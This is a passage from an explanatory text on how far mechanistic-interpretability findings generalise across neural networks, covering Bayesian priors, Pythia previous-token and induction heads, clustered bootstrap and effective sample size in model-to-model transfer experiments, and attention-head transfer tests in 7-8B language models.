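With π = 0.1, five successes raise the posterior probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/6), or 0.40. Most of this increase occurs because the uniform alternative gives half of its probability to rates below 0.5, which five successes make very unlikely.

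The more interesting alternative to the universal claim is "nearly always". A Beta(9, 1) prior represents this, with a mean of 0.9 and most of its weight on high rates. Five successes have probability 9/14, or 0.64, under this prior, compared with 1/6 under the uniform prior. They therefore raise the probability of the universal claim from 0.10 to only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64), or 0.15. If the alternative is a rate of exactly 0.99, five successes have probability 0.95 and barely change the probability of the universal claim.

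| Successes, no failures | Alternative: uniform | Alternative: Beta(9, 1) | Alternative: exactly 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Data can separate two hypotheses only to the extent that the hypotheses predict different data. A small sample will usually contain no failures whether the true success rate is 100% or 99%, so it will rarely separate the two. It takes 299 successes without a failure before the data are at least 20 times as likely under a 100% success rate as under a 99% rate.

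For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. The two analyses give very different probabilities of universality but similar predictions for the next network. After five successes, the chance that the next network also succeeds is 91% with the uniform alternative and 94% with Beta(9, 1), even though Beta(9, 1) gives universality the lower probability.

### Where the prior could come from

Winkler and colleagues argue for informative priors partly because supposedly neutral priors imply beliefs that nobody holds. A symmetric prior gives even odds that a new drug harms more than half of the patients who take it. The same prior gives even odds that a mechanism found in one network is absent from most others. That seems too pessimistic for networks trained with the same recipe and a different seed, though it may be reasonable for a new architecture.

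They find it fairly easy to elicit an informative prior. An expert states the average they expect and one or two percentiles, and the analyst fits a beta distribution. For the contrast agent, the prior's average was the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. For transfer, someone who expects a rate of 0.9 and is about 96% sure that it exceeds 0.7 holds roughly the Beta(9, 1) prior. This prior carries as much weight as ten earlier networks, nine of which had the mechanism, so a critic can ask what evidence justifies that much weight.

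Theory can supply part of the answer. Zhong and colleagues prove that any function that treats a and b alike and only adds multiples of their sines and cosines must contain the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2). A network with constant attention has to start from such sums, so there is reason to expect the pizza algorithm's dependence on a − b before training any network. They add that real networks could be more complicated. Theoretical expectations can also be wrong. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks that reorder five items to learn representations of at most four dimensions, because these are simpler, but the networks commonly learned five-dimensional ones.

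For the universal claim itself, π should be very small unless something forces the result. If a recipe draws its starting weights from a normal distribution, any network is a possible starting point, including one that already works as a pizza. Such a start is extremely improbable, but training might well leave the pizza in place, which would put the transfer rate slightly below 1. A proof that training always leads to the clock could justify a large π. Without one, 25 successes can't distinguish "always" from "all but one time in a thousand".

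Earlier studies can supply a prior for the rate, but these studies show that the prior should depend heavily on the kind of transfer. When Nanda and colleagues repeated training with the same recipe and different seeds, the same broad algorithm reappeared in all four repeats. Changing the attention in the architecture, however, was enough to produce a different algorithm. A researcher who used the four repeats as a prior for transfer across architectures would have confidently and wrongly expected the same algorithm.

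Winkler and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the prior by varying its weight from 1 to 5,000 patients while keeping the expected risk of the contrast agent fixed. The upper limit on the risk changed considerably but never exceeded 0.4%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. Interpretability researchers can run the same test by varying π and the alternative. For five successes, the result ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 even with π fixed at 0.1, so a single figure would mostly reflect the choice of alternative.

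Their warning about cautious inputs applies here too. Using a uniform prior on the transfer rate as the alternative to a universal claim is not cautious, even though the prior assumes little, because it compares the claim mainly with low rates that nobody was defending. A researcher who wants to be cautious should instead compare the universal claim with the claim that transfer nearly always occurs.

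## Previous-token heads across the Pythia models

Retraining a language model takes far more computation than retraining a network that adds two numbers, so most language models are trained only once. The Pythia models, a family of open English-language models built for research, are an exception. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest, all from different random seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used these copies to study the *previous-token head*, one of the simplest parts of a language model. This attention head attends mainly to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one.

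### Thirty-six training runs

Trott examined 36 training runs, with nine seeds at each of four model sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). From each run, Trott used 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Twelve come from the first 1,000 steps (steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000), and the last comes from the end of training at step 143,000. The test texts were sentences from the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

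For a sentence of n tokens, Trott scored each head h by

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A_h(i, j) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to token j. The shares for each token add up to 1, so R_h is the average share that goes to the preceding token. To follow a run through training, Trott took the highest score of any head at each checkpoint.

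This score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion training tokens, at all four model sizes. One curve fitted to all 36 runs, with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. In the smallest model, the rise began at about the same point for all nine seeds and on all ten stories. The checkpoints around the rise are roughly a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing are hard to see.

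The heads' position varied more. The smallest model has six layers of four heads, and its previous-token heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Position was not very consistent across model sizes either, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The results on position, but not those on timing, also changed when Trott used a different measure, which compared attention to the previous token with each token's attention to itself.

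Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. All three effects were significant at the 0.1% level, but the 36 runs are better evidence about seeds than about size because they cover only four sizes. A general conclusion about size has to treat each size as one observation, just as random-effect inference treats each animal as one. If the four architectures differed for reasons unrelated to size, their averages would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24. The higher peaks may also be partly a selection effect, since larger models have more heads from which to take the highest score.

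### What attention patterns leave open

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what the head passes on or whether any later component uses it. A head could always attend to the previous token and still have no effect on the output. Trott acknowledges that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what the head does. The later post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, also by Trott, calls the test "purely behavioral" and says that identifying the function would require a causal intervention.

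In *Start Making Sense(s)*, a related study that used such an intervention, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". According to Trott's post *How a model got its weights*, disabling the heads that attend from "lamb" to the adjective harmed performance more than disabling random heads did. It did not remove the ability, especially in larger models, where other heads could perform the same function. Changing the sentences, for example by moving the informative word, disrupted the heads in smaller models more easily. Those heads may simply have been attending to the previous token, while heads in larger models may have responded to the grammatical relation, and both kinds would attend from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb".

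### Which models nine seeds speak for

In the smallest model, all nine seeds showed the rise in attention around step 1,000. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the proportion of that model's seeds that would show it is 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.72. *How a model got its weights* describes the seeds as sharing the order of their training data, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained them, report that each seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. The bound therefore applies to seeds that differ in both ways.

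The same runs support different bounds for other populations. For the calculation, suppose that all 36 runs showed the rise:

| Population | Unit | Count | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds of the smallest model | Training run | 9/9 | 0.72 |
| New runs, in equal numbers from the four sizes | Training run | 36/36 | 0.92 |
| Other Pythia sizes | Size | 4/4 | 0.47, if the sizes were a random sample |
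| Other training data | Dataset | 1/1 | 0.05, if the dataset was a random draw |
| Other model families | Family | 1/1 | 0.05, if the family was a random draw |

The bound of 0.92 is valid even if the four sizes have different success rates, because for a given average rate, success in every trial is most likely when the rates are equal. But the bound applies only to those four sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained nine new seeds of a model with 31 million parameters, which Trott left out. Researchers could use those seeds to test, with little extra work, whether the pattern extends to a new size.

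Even "runs of this recipe" needs a careful definition. Two of the new 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their training error, and van der Wal and colleagues classed them as outliers because of their low accuracy. A researcher who discards such runs is studying only successful runs, rather than all runs of the recipe.

Trott defines a *model instance* by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. The nine seeds vary the initial parameters and the order of the data, but keep the architecture and dataset fixed. The calculation 0.05^(1/9) therefore applies only to models with that architecture and dataset, and training more seeds would not extend it to others.

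Testing other available models would help, but they aren't a random sample of any obvious population. If the population is every language model that someone could train, nobody has defined the probability of drawing one architecture or dataset over another. If it is every existing language model, researchers can't look inside many of the commercial ones. They could draw at random from a list of openly available models, but that list would reflect what companies and laboratories chose to build and release, including many variants of a few popular models, and the answer would change as the list did. Developers also copy designs that have worked, so existing models are probably more alike than possible ones, and a count among them may overstate how common a mechanism would be in new designs.

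Researchers choose from this list by convenience. Trott needed a family with several seeds and saved checkpoints, and ran the models on a laptop. Trott raises the shortage of such families as an objection to the whole programme and adds that "the problem is even worse", because the models that exist don't represent the possible ones either. Trott answers that a question can matter even when it is hard to investigate. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose as a practical minimum that anyone who doesn't sample test examples at random should describe the target population and argue that the examples represent it. The same requirement would suit a choice of models.

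Trott also considers the objection that the heads are very simple and the seeds very similar. Trott replies that this was deliberate, because if generalisation is possible anywhere, it should be possible here. The study is therefore a good test of whether the approach could fail early, but success in the easiest case is much weaker evidence about complicated mechanisms or more varied models.

### Five ways for mechanisms to correspond

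A count of successes also depends on what qualifies as "the same mechanism" in another model. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, by analogy with the ways neuroscientists classify cells:

| Correspondence | What two models would share | Evidence on previous-token heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The components do the same job | Attention pattern only |
| Development | They form at a similar point in training | High consistency |
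| Position | They occupy the same layer, or a similar relative depth | Limited consistency |
| Relations | They interact with other components in the same way | Not tested |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activity | Not tested |

All nine seeds of the smallest model formed the heads around step 1,000, but some formed them in layer 3 and others in layer 4. The count is therefore nine out of nine for development, but at most eight out of nine for position. Eight out of nine would give a lower bound of 0.57, and a split of five to four would give 0.25 for the more common layer. Claiming only that the heads form "in layer 3 or 4" would bring the count back to nine, but Trott would not have known to make that claim before seeing the data.

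Rivière and Trott found the same contrast for the disambiguation heads. Across seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, the ability developed on a very similar schedule, but the layer with the key heads varied. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared the attention patterns of whole models. They trained most of their small architectures 50 times each and matched each head with the most similar head in every other run. In one eight-layer architecture, the average similarity between a head and its best match in the same layer fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. When they allowed matches from any layer, most still came from a similar depth, but matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out across neighbouring layers. Layers 3 and 4 of a six-layer model are in that middle region, so some movement between them is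 unsurprising.

Adding weight decay to training made heads considerably more stable in these experiments. Consistency across seeds therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and it might be higher or lower across nine seeds trained with a different recipe.

A shared development schedule also can't show that two heads are the same mechanism. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which several different circuits, including name movers, appeared in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion training tokens. Two heads with unrelated functions could therefore both form in that window.

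Trott agrees that function is probably the only correspondence strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but argues that the others are still useful because they reveal how models differ and can increase confidence in a match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard for function, based on *causal abstraction*. Two networks share an interpretation if the same simple program describes both, meaning that changing a step of the program has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of either network. To test their methods, the researchers built networks with two to six layers that all carried out the same program. Each step can't be at the same absolute position in all of these networks, so requiring the same position would reject genuine matches.

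### A need built into the training task

The best argument for extrapolating from a few models is based on a mechanism's function. The leading example is *induction heads*, which complete repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit made of a previous-token head and, in a later layer, an induction head. The previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Dursley" carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head uses this information to attend to the position of "Dursley" and copy that token.

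The argument for extrapolation is that language models are trained to predict the next token, and ordinary text repeats so many names and phrases that copying what came next last time improves the predictions. Two attention heads can do this copying if the second works on the output of the first, so training should tend to produce the circuit in any transformer with at least two layers. Trott adds that the function concerns sequences of tokens, which are what models process, rather than a human category that researchers imposed in advance. Indirect object identification, by contrast, is a linguist's description of a rare kind of sentence.

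Unlike a count, this argument predicts where induction heads should be missing. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form the circuit because its heads can't use each other's output. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every ordinary model with more than one layer and in none with a single layer. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and models with more layers improved earlier in training.

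### Removing the need

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested the argument by making copying less useful. No induction heads formed when a model saw at most 16 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for repetition, or when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

They then trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably it had the same successor as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the successor was the same at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When the successor was the same only 10% of the time, induction heads did not form however often tokens recurred. These results strongly support the link between the training task and the mechanism, because the heads did not form when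 a token's earlier successor was a poor guide to its next one.

In another experiment, however, Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was independent of the one before it, then added repeated pairs. Copying would have improved the predictions, but no head passed their main test, even when repetition was frequent and highly reliable. Other measures showed partial signs of induction. A benefit from copying is therefore not always enough, because training also has to produce the mechanism.

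The timing depended on the recipe. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the number of training steps before induction heads appear as

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. All Pythia models have the same B and C (1,024 and 2,048), so the formula gives the same step for every size. With 16 sequences per batch instead of 1,024, the heads would take 64^0.37, or about 4.7, times as many steps. Trott's previous-token heads belong to the same circuit, so their appearance around step 1,000 is probably also specific to the Pythia recipe, even if the heads themselves are widespread.

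A different architecture can also meet the same need in another way. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying. On repeated random sequences, these models copied better than ordinary models of the same size, but they had 4 induction heads compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The argument from function predicts fewer induction heads when something else does the copying. But the result also limits that argument, because the usefulness of a job only makes it likely that some mechanism will do it, and there may be more than one candidate, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this even in GPT-2, where some induction heads seem to find the right token by its position instead of through a previous-token head.

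### What induction heads explain

Finding induction heads in a model doesn't show how much of its behaviour they produce. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement by comparing the error at the 500th token with that at the 50th. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of it. They did not run this experiment on their larger models, where their evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. They point out that other heads that work in combination might also form then, and that larger models have more room for them.

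Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the model and the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models that had to predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Aoyama and colleagues also cite a study by Yin and Steinhardt, which found that a different set of heads carries out learning from a few worked examples, another common meaning of in-context learning.

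It is therefore reasonable to expect induction heads in a new transformer, even before examining it, if it has several layers, has no separate copying component and was trained on ordinary text. This expectation doesn't require a random sample of models, because it is based on the training task and on experiments that removed the cause. It doesn't cover how many induction heads the model has, which layers they are in or how much they contribute to in-context learning. Few other mechanisms are supported by an argument this good.

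### Extrapolating or testing again

Trott agrees that generalisation is not a concern for a researcher who only wants to understand one important model. But much of the field hopes to find circuits that recur across models, which would save starting again with each new one.

A more practical objection is that automated methods may soon find circuits in any model on demand. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how those circuits resemble each other, and a theory to explain why. That is a good reason to keep studying correspondence, but the objection holds for individual cases. If it is easy to test a model directly and the test is reliable, the result is better evidence than extrapolation from other models. Extrapolation is most useful for models whose internals researchers can't access or that don't exist yet.

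Those will often be larger than the models already studied, so it matters whether larger models are more alike. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott reports that seeds of larger models tend to converge earlier and more closely than seeds of smaller ones, across various behaviours and internal mechanisms. But when Trott mapped the runs by how similarly their previous-token heads developed, the nine seeds of the smallest model formed the tightest cluster relative to its distance from the others, and seeds of larger models were more spread out. The larger sizes were closer to one another than to the smallest, though, so they may be better guides to each other than the smallest is to any of them.

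## 7,168 successful transfers among eight models

Trott's attention patterns could not show whether a head in one model could replace its counterpart in another. A more direct test is to transfer internal activity from one model to another and check whether the second model can use it. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) describes such an experiment, with 7,168 transfers between eight small networks and no failures. A few models can produce a very large count because any two can be paired and each pair can be tested on many inputs.

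### What the models exchange

In the lookup task, the input links keys to values, with five possible keys and four possible values, and the model must output the value linked to a queried key. Partway through, each model must compress its intermediate results into a *packet* of four numbers, and the rest of the model computes the answer from that packet. All eight models follow the same public specification of what a packet should mean.

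In a transfer test, Bagheri replaces the packet in one model (the recipient) with a packet from another model (the donor), without translating the packet or giving the recipient extra training. The test succeeds if the recipient gives exactly the right answer, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

Bagheri divided 640 problems, called *sources*, into 384 for training, 128 for admission and 128 for the final test. To be admitted, models had to pass checks on sources they had not trained on. A generic transformer failed, so Bagheri switched to an architecture that takes the query into account, and all eight models of this design passed. They had different starting weights, and four were trained with cross-entropy loss and four with the Brier score. Bagheri fixed the set of models and the test rules before running the final test.

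Each of the 8 donors supplied packets to 7 recipients, giving 56 directed pairs with 128 sources each. All 8 × 7 × 128 = 7,168 outcomes were correct. When the donor's packet encoded a wrong answer, the recipients never gave the original correct one, so they were relying on the packet. They scored only 93.75% on artificial packets that had a 1 for the right value and 0 for the others. The perfect result therefore applies to packets that these models produce, and doesn't extend to every packet with the right meaning.

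### An interval from 1.000 to 1.000

Bagheri says that the 7,168 outcomes are not independent trials, because they reuse the same models and sources. The analysis therefore used a *clustered bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups of related outcomes. The resulting 95% interval ran from 1.000 to 1.000, but Bagheri warns that this doesn't guarantee accuracy on unseen sources.

Resampling by group doesn't prevent the collapse that affects the ordinary bootstrap when every test succeeds. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) analyses a version for tables of data, which draws rows and columns at random with replacement and keeps the cells where they meet. Every value in the new table comes from the old one, so resampling a table of successes always gives another table of successes. Bagheri describes the resampled groups as models and sources in one place, and as pairs and sources in another.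 The choice would normally matter, since two pairs can share a model, but here both give an average of exactly 1.

### Four ways to count the same data

The exact bound for a perfect run, 0.05^(1/n), does give a usable answer, but it requires a choice of n.

| What counts as one trial | Successes | Lower bound | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 7,168/7,168 | 0.9996 | How often does an exchange work if donor, recipient and source are all new each time? |
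| One source | 128/128 | 0.977 | How often would a new source pass between all 56 pairs of these models? |
| One model | 8/8 | 0.69 | How many new models from this recipe would be compatible? |
| One separate pair | 4/4 | 0.47 | How often would two new models from this recipe understand each other? |

The first bound would be valid if every exchange had used two fresh models, which would have taken 14,336 of them.

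Counting sources is reasonable for a conclusion about the eight existing models if the held-out sources are a random sample. By that count, up to 2.3% of new sources could still fail in at least one pair. The sources may also be less varied than one would expect from their number, since they share only four possible answers.

Because each exchange involves two models, counting eight models requires assuming that each model is either sound or unsound and that an exchange succeeds whenever both models are sound. The last count avoids this assumption by dividing the eight models into four pairs that share no models, for example by matching each cross-entropy model with a Brier model. A pair succeeds if all its exchanges succeed in both directions. The two bounds agree, because if 69% of models are sound, both models in a random pair are sound about 47% of the time (0.69²). If the assumption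 holds, the other 24 possible pairs add no information, since they reuse the same eight models.

### Effective sample size

Between full independence and complete dependence, the standard tool is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent units that would carry as much information as the dependent ones observed. Suppose that n outcomes fall into clusters of m each. Every outcome has variance σ², two outcomes from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and different clusters are independent. The sum of one cluster then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

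mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

An average of n_eff independent outcomes would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is called the *design effect*, and ρ is the *intracluster correlation*, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives an example from medicine. An investigator asked four doctors to recruit 32 patients each, because 128 patients should have given an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect. With ρ at only 0.017, the design effect was 1.53, so the 128 patients gave as much information as 84 independent patients, and the chance of detecting the effect fell to 61%.

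In Bagheri's data, each donor accounts for 7 × 128 = 896 outcomes, so even a small correlation among them has a large effect on the effective sample size. The exact bounds in the table use this effective sample size, with each donor as a cluster.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,168 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 720 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.83 |
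| 1 | 8 | 0.69 |

Adding sources would barely increase the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, however large the clusters are. For eight donors and ρ = 0.1, that limit is 80. Doubling the number of sources would raise the effective sample size from 79.2 to 79.6, while doubling the number of models would raise it to about 159.

The bounds in the last column are approximate because the formula accounts only for the variance of an average, and the chance of a perfect result depends on more than that variance. Suppose that 69% of donors never fail and the rest succeed 41% of the time. The correlation is then 0.5 and the average success rate is 0.82, slightly below the bound of 0.83, but eight donors from this population would still give a perfect result 5% of the time.

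### Donors, recipients and sources at once

The formula also assumes each outcome belongs to one cluster, but every exchange here belongs to three, defined by its donor, its recipient and its source. Statisticians call this a *crossed* design. If the source is the cluster, m is 56 and a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 1,100 effective trials instead of 79. If both kinds of dependence are present, neither figure is right.

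Owen gives the variance of an average for tables with two crossed factors. Extending it to three, and leaving out interactions between them, gives

σ_D²/8 + σ_R²/8 + σ_S²/128 + σ_E²/7,168,

where the four variances come from differences between donors, between recipients and between sources, and from remaining noise. If the first three each make up 10% of the total, the effective sample size is about 39. It drops to about 20 if a model that is a good donor is always an equally good recipient, since the donors and recipients are the same eight models.

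Ignoring the crossing can cause very large errors. Owen calculates that in a set of over 100 million Netflix film ratings, the average rating is for a film with about 56,200 ratings. A bootstrap that treats the ratings as independent underestimates the part of the variance due to films by about that factor. Resampling rows and columns separately slightly overestimates the variance, but McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, as an experiment with donors, recipients and sources requires. But the mathematical support for such methods comes from large tables. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) justifies row-and-column resampling in the limit of ever more data, so it doesn't guarantee accurate results with eight models.

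### Why a perfect result hides the correlation

Researchers normally estimate ρ by comparing the variation between clusters with the total variation. When every outcome is a success, both are zero and the ratio is undefined. The data are equally consistent with exchanges being independent and almost never failing, and with each donor either always working or always failing, where all eight happened to work. More successful exchanges among the same models wouldn't show which is true.

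A correlation from another field is a poor substitute. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups of students lie between 0 and 0.20, but networks could be much more consistent than students.

Another of Bagheri's experiments gives a better idea of the size of the uncertainty, because some of its exchanges failed. Four models learned a similar lookup task without instruction about what their packets should mean, and four others also learned the public meaning. All eight did the task perfectly on their own. On 108 new sources, exchanges within the second group always succeeded, while those within the first succeeded 35.65% of the time, a difference of 64.35 percentage points. Treating the 1,296 outcomes in the first group as independent would give an interval for the difference of about plus or minus 2.6 points. Bagheri's bootstrap, which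 accounted for the shared models and sources, gave an interval from 27.78 to 100 points.

About seven independent trials would produce an interval that wide. If the donor were the only source of dependence, ρ would be roughly 0.6. Models without a common convention should differ more than the eight in the main experiment, so this value doesn't apply directly to those eight. It does show that a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes from the same model is realistic.

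### What the eight models have in common

Bagheri calls the models "independently trained", meaning that they are separate models developed under one coordinated task, specification and recipe. The eight in the main experiment had the same 384 training sources, type of architecture and admission checks. No model had access to another's weights or internal activity.

Whether the eight models count as independent, given this shared background, depends on which population the conclusion covers. If it covers new models from the same recipe, the eight are separate draws, like the seeds in modular addition. If it covers models in general, they resemble eight patients of one doctor, and in the extreme case they count as one success out of one.

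There is good evidence that a shared cause produced the success. In a related experiment, Bagheri removed the part of training that taught models the public meaning of the packet. The models could still do the task, but the benefit of receiving a correct packet instead of a corrupted one fell from 0.968 to −0.006, on a scale where 1 is the recipient's normal performance. A single training decision can therefore make all the exchanges in a group succeed or fail together.

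Admission checks can also raise the apparent success rate. Bagheri's checks rejected a whole architecture and none of the eight final models, so the results don't show how often transfer would have succeeded with that architecture. When checks exclude individual models, the bound covers only the models that pass. If a researcher discarded any of the Pythia runs, for example, the bound would not cover them.

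Large language models usually share more than this. Developers copy successful designs and train on overlapping web text. They also train smaller models on the outputs of a larger *teacher*, so two models from different companies may have learned from the same source. Killip and colleagues describe a similar problem with doctors in the same practice, who tend to resemble one another, so the practice becomes a third level above patients and doctors. Ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of 0.74 if the models are independent, but only 0.22 if they come from two families whose members always behave alike.

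### Remedies when there are few clusters

*Clustered standard errors* are the most common remedy. The formula takes the usual variance and, for each pair of outcomes in the same cluster, adds the product of their deviations from the average. When all the outcomes are successes, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero.

Even with mixed outcomes, these errors are doubtful when there are few clusters. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that the usual tests become unreliable when clusters are few or very uneven. It recommends the *cluster jackknife*, which is generally more reliable and repeats the calculation with one cluster left out at a time. Economists also use the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviations. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that this method can work remarkably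 well with very few clusters but tends to get worse as their number falls. Eight clusters allow only 2⁸ = 256 different samples. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the known guarantees for a small, fixed number of clusters require the clusters to be alike in rather restrictive ways. None of this helps when every transfer succeeds, because leaving out one model still gives an average of 1, and the wild bootstrap needs a test statistic that would involve dividing by zero.

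A *hierarchical Bayesian model* still works in this case because its prior adds information that the data lack. In the version Bowyer and colleagues tested, each cluster's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution around an overall rate θ. A second parameter, d, controls how similar the clusters are, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ = 1/(1 + d). Of the methods they compared on clustered data, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size, but they simulated the data from the same priors that the method assumes.

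Their priors give a 95% lower limit on θ of roughly 0.83 when applied to the eight donors, ignoring recipients and sources. The prior for d has a mean of 1, which makes high correlations likely, with a median correlation of 0.59. Raising that mean to 10 while keeping the same shape increases the limit to about 0.89. Fixing the correlation at 1 instead gives a limit of 0.72. A group that reports one of these limits after a perfect run should therefore report the others too.

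The simplest remedy, as in random-effect tests on monkeys, is to reduce each independent group to one result. Bagheri did this in an experiment on packets whose public meaning covered only part of the task. The experiment used four separately trained populations of models, and its error bars came from the four population averages. With four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. This method discards detail and gives wide intervals, but it requires no estimate of ρ within the groups. For yes-or-no results, the exact bound applies again, with n equal to the number of families, recipes or separate pairs.

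Another of Bagheri's experiments had less perfect results but supports a stronger conclusion about new models when reduced in the same way. It exchanged packets between 50 transformers and 50 *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. On the scale where 1 is the recipient's normal performance, a correct packet's average benefit over a corrupted one was only 0.83 in one direction and 0.79 in the other, but every pair showed a benefit. Matching each transformer with a different GRU gives 50 separate pairs, all successful by this looser standard, and a lower bound of 0.94 instead of 0.47. Bagheri kept all 50 GRUs in the analysis, including two that had failed the admission checks. The bound applies only to these two recipes, and GRUs with one layer instead of two failed those checks much more often.

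## Attention-head roles that failed to transfer

Bagheri trained models to exchange packets, and every exchange worked. In ordinary language models, researchers often infer an attention head's role from weaker evidence. They show that disabling the head harms a behaviour, that its activity contains information about the task, and that restoring that activity repairs the harm. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether heads with all three properties also pass a transfer test. If a head makes the model add, copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add there too. None of the heads Quirke tested did this cleanly. These failures are harder to interpret than a run of successes, because a transfer test can fail even when the mechanism is present.

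### Choosing the heads

Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). Each model answered five types of question (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times), with 25 prompts per type. Factual questions were a sixth type, used as a control. Quirke calls each of the 18 combinations of model and question type a cell.

Quirke looked for candidates by disabling one head at a time (setting its output to zero) and measuring how far the log probability of the correct answer fell. A head's *selectivity* is the fall on the target task minus the largest fall on any other task. The five most selective heads in each cell became its candidates. Disabling all five harmed mainly the target task in 13 cells and harmed other tasks as well in two. The remaining three cells failed the selectivity criterion. Because the candidates were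 picked from hundreds of heads for their high selectivity, they may look more selective than they are. In Qwen's arithmetic cell, disabling the leading head on a larger set of 120 prompts turned 9% of answers from right to wrong, but it also did this to up to 10% of answers on other tasks.

Quirke then trained simple classifiers to recognise the kind of question from the activity of each set of five heads. The classifiers were right 76% to 93% of the time. But heads drawn at random from the same layers distinguished the kinds of question at least as well, so this result gives little information about the selected heads in particular.

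Finally, Quirke disabled heads and restored their normal activity on either the prompt alone or the answer alone. Some heads, such as the leading one for arithmetic in Qwen, matter almost only during the answer. A head that carries the requested operation should matter while the model reads the prompt, so the heads that mattered during the prompt were the best candidates for a transfer test.

### Copying a head's activity into another prompt

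Qwen's leading head looked promising on questions about clock times. Restoring its activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the harm from disabling it, while restoring its activity on the answer repaired 6%. Quirke copied the head's activity from a question that required adding hours into a matching question that required subtracting them. This raised the log probability of the "addition" answer by 1.21, more than tripling its probability.

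As a control, Quirke copied activity from a prompt that asked for the *same* operation as the target prompt but differed in other ways. This raised the log probability of the "addition" answer by 1.34 and also made impossible answers more likely. The head had therefore carried over something general about the other prompt, and the operation made no visible difference. Without the control, the first result could have been mistaken for a successful transfer.

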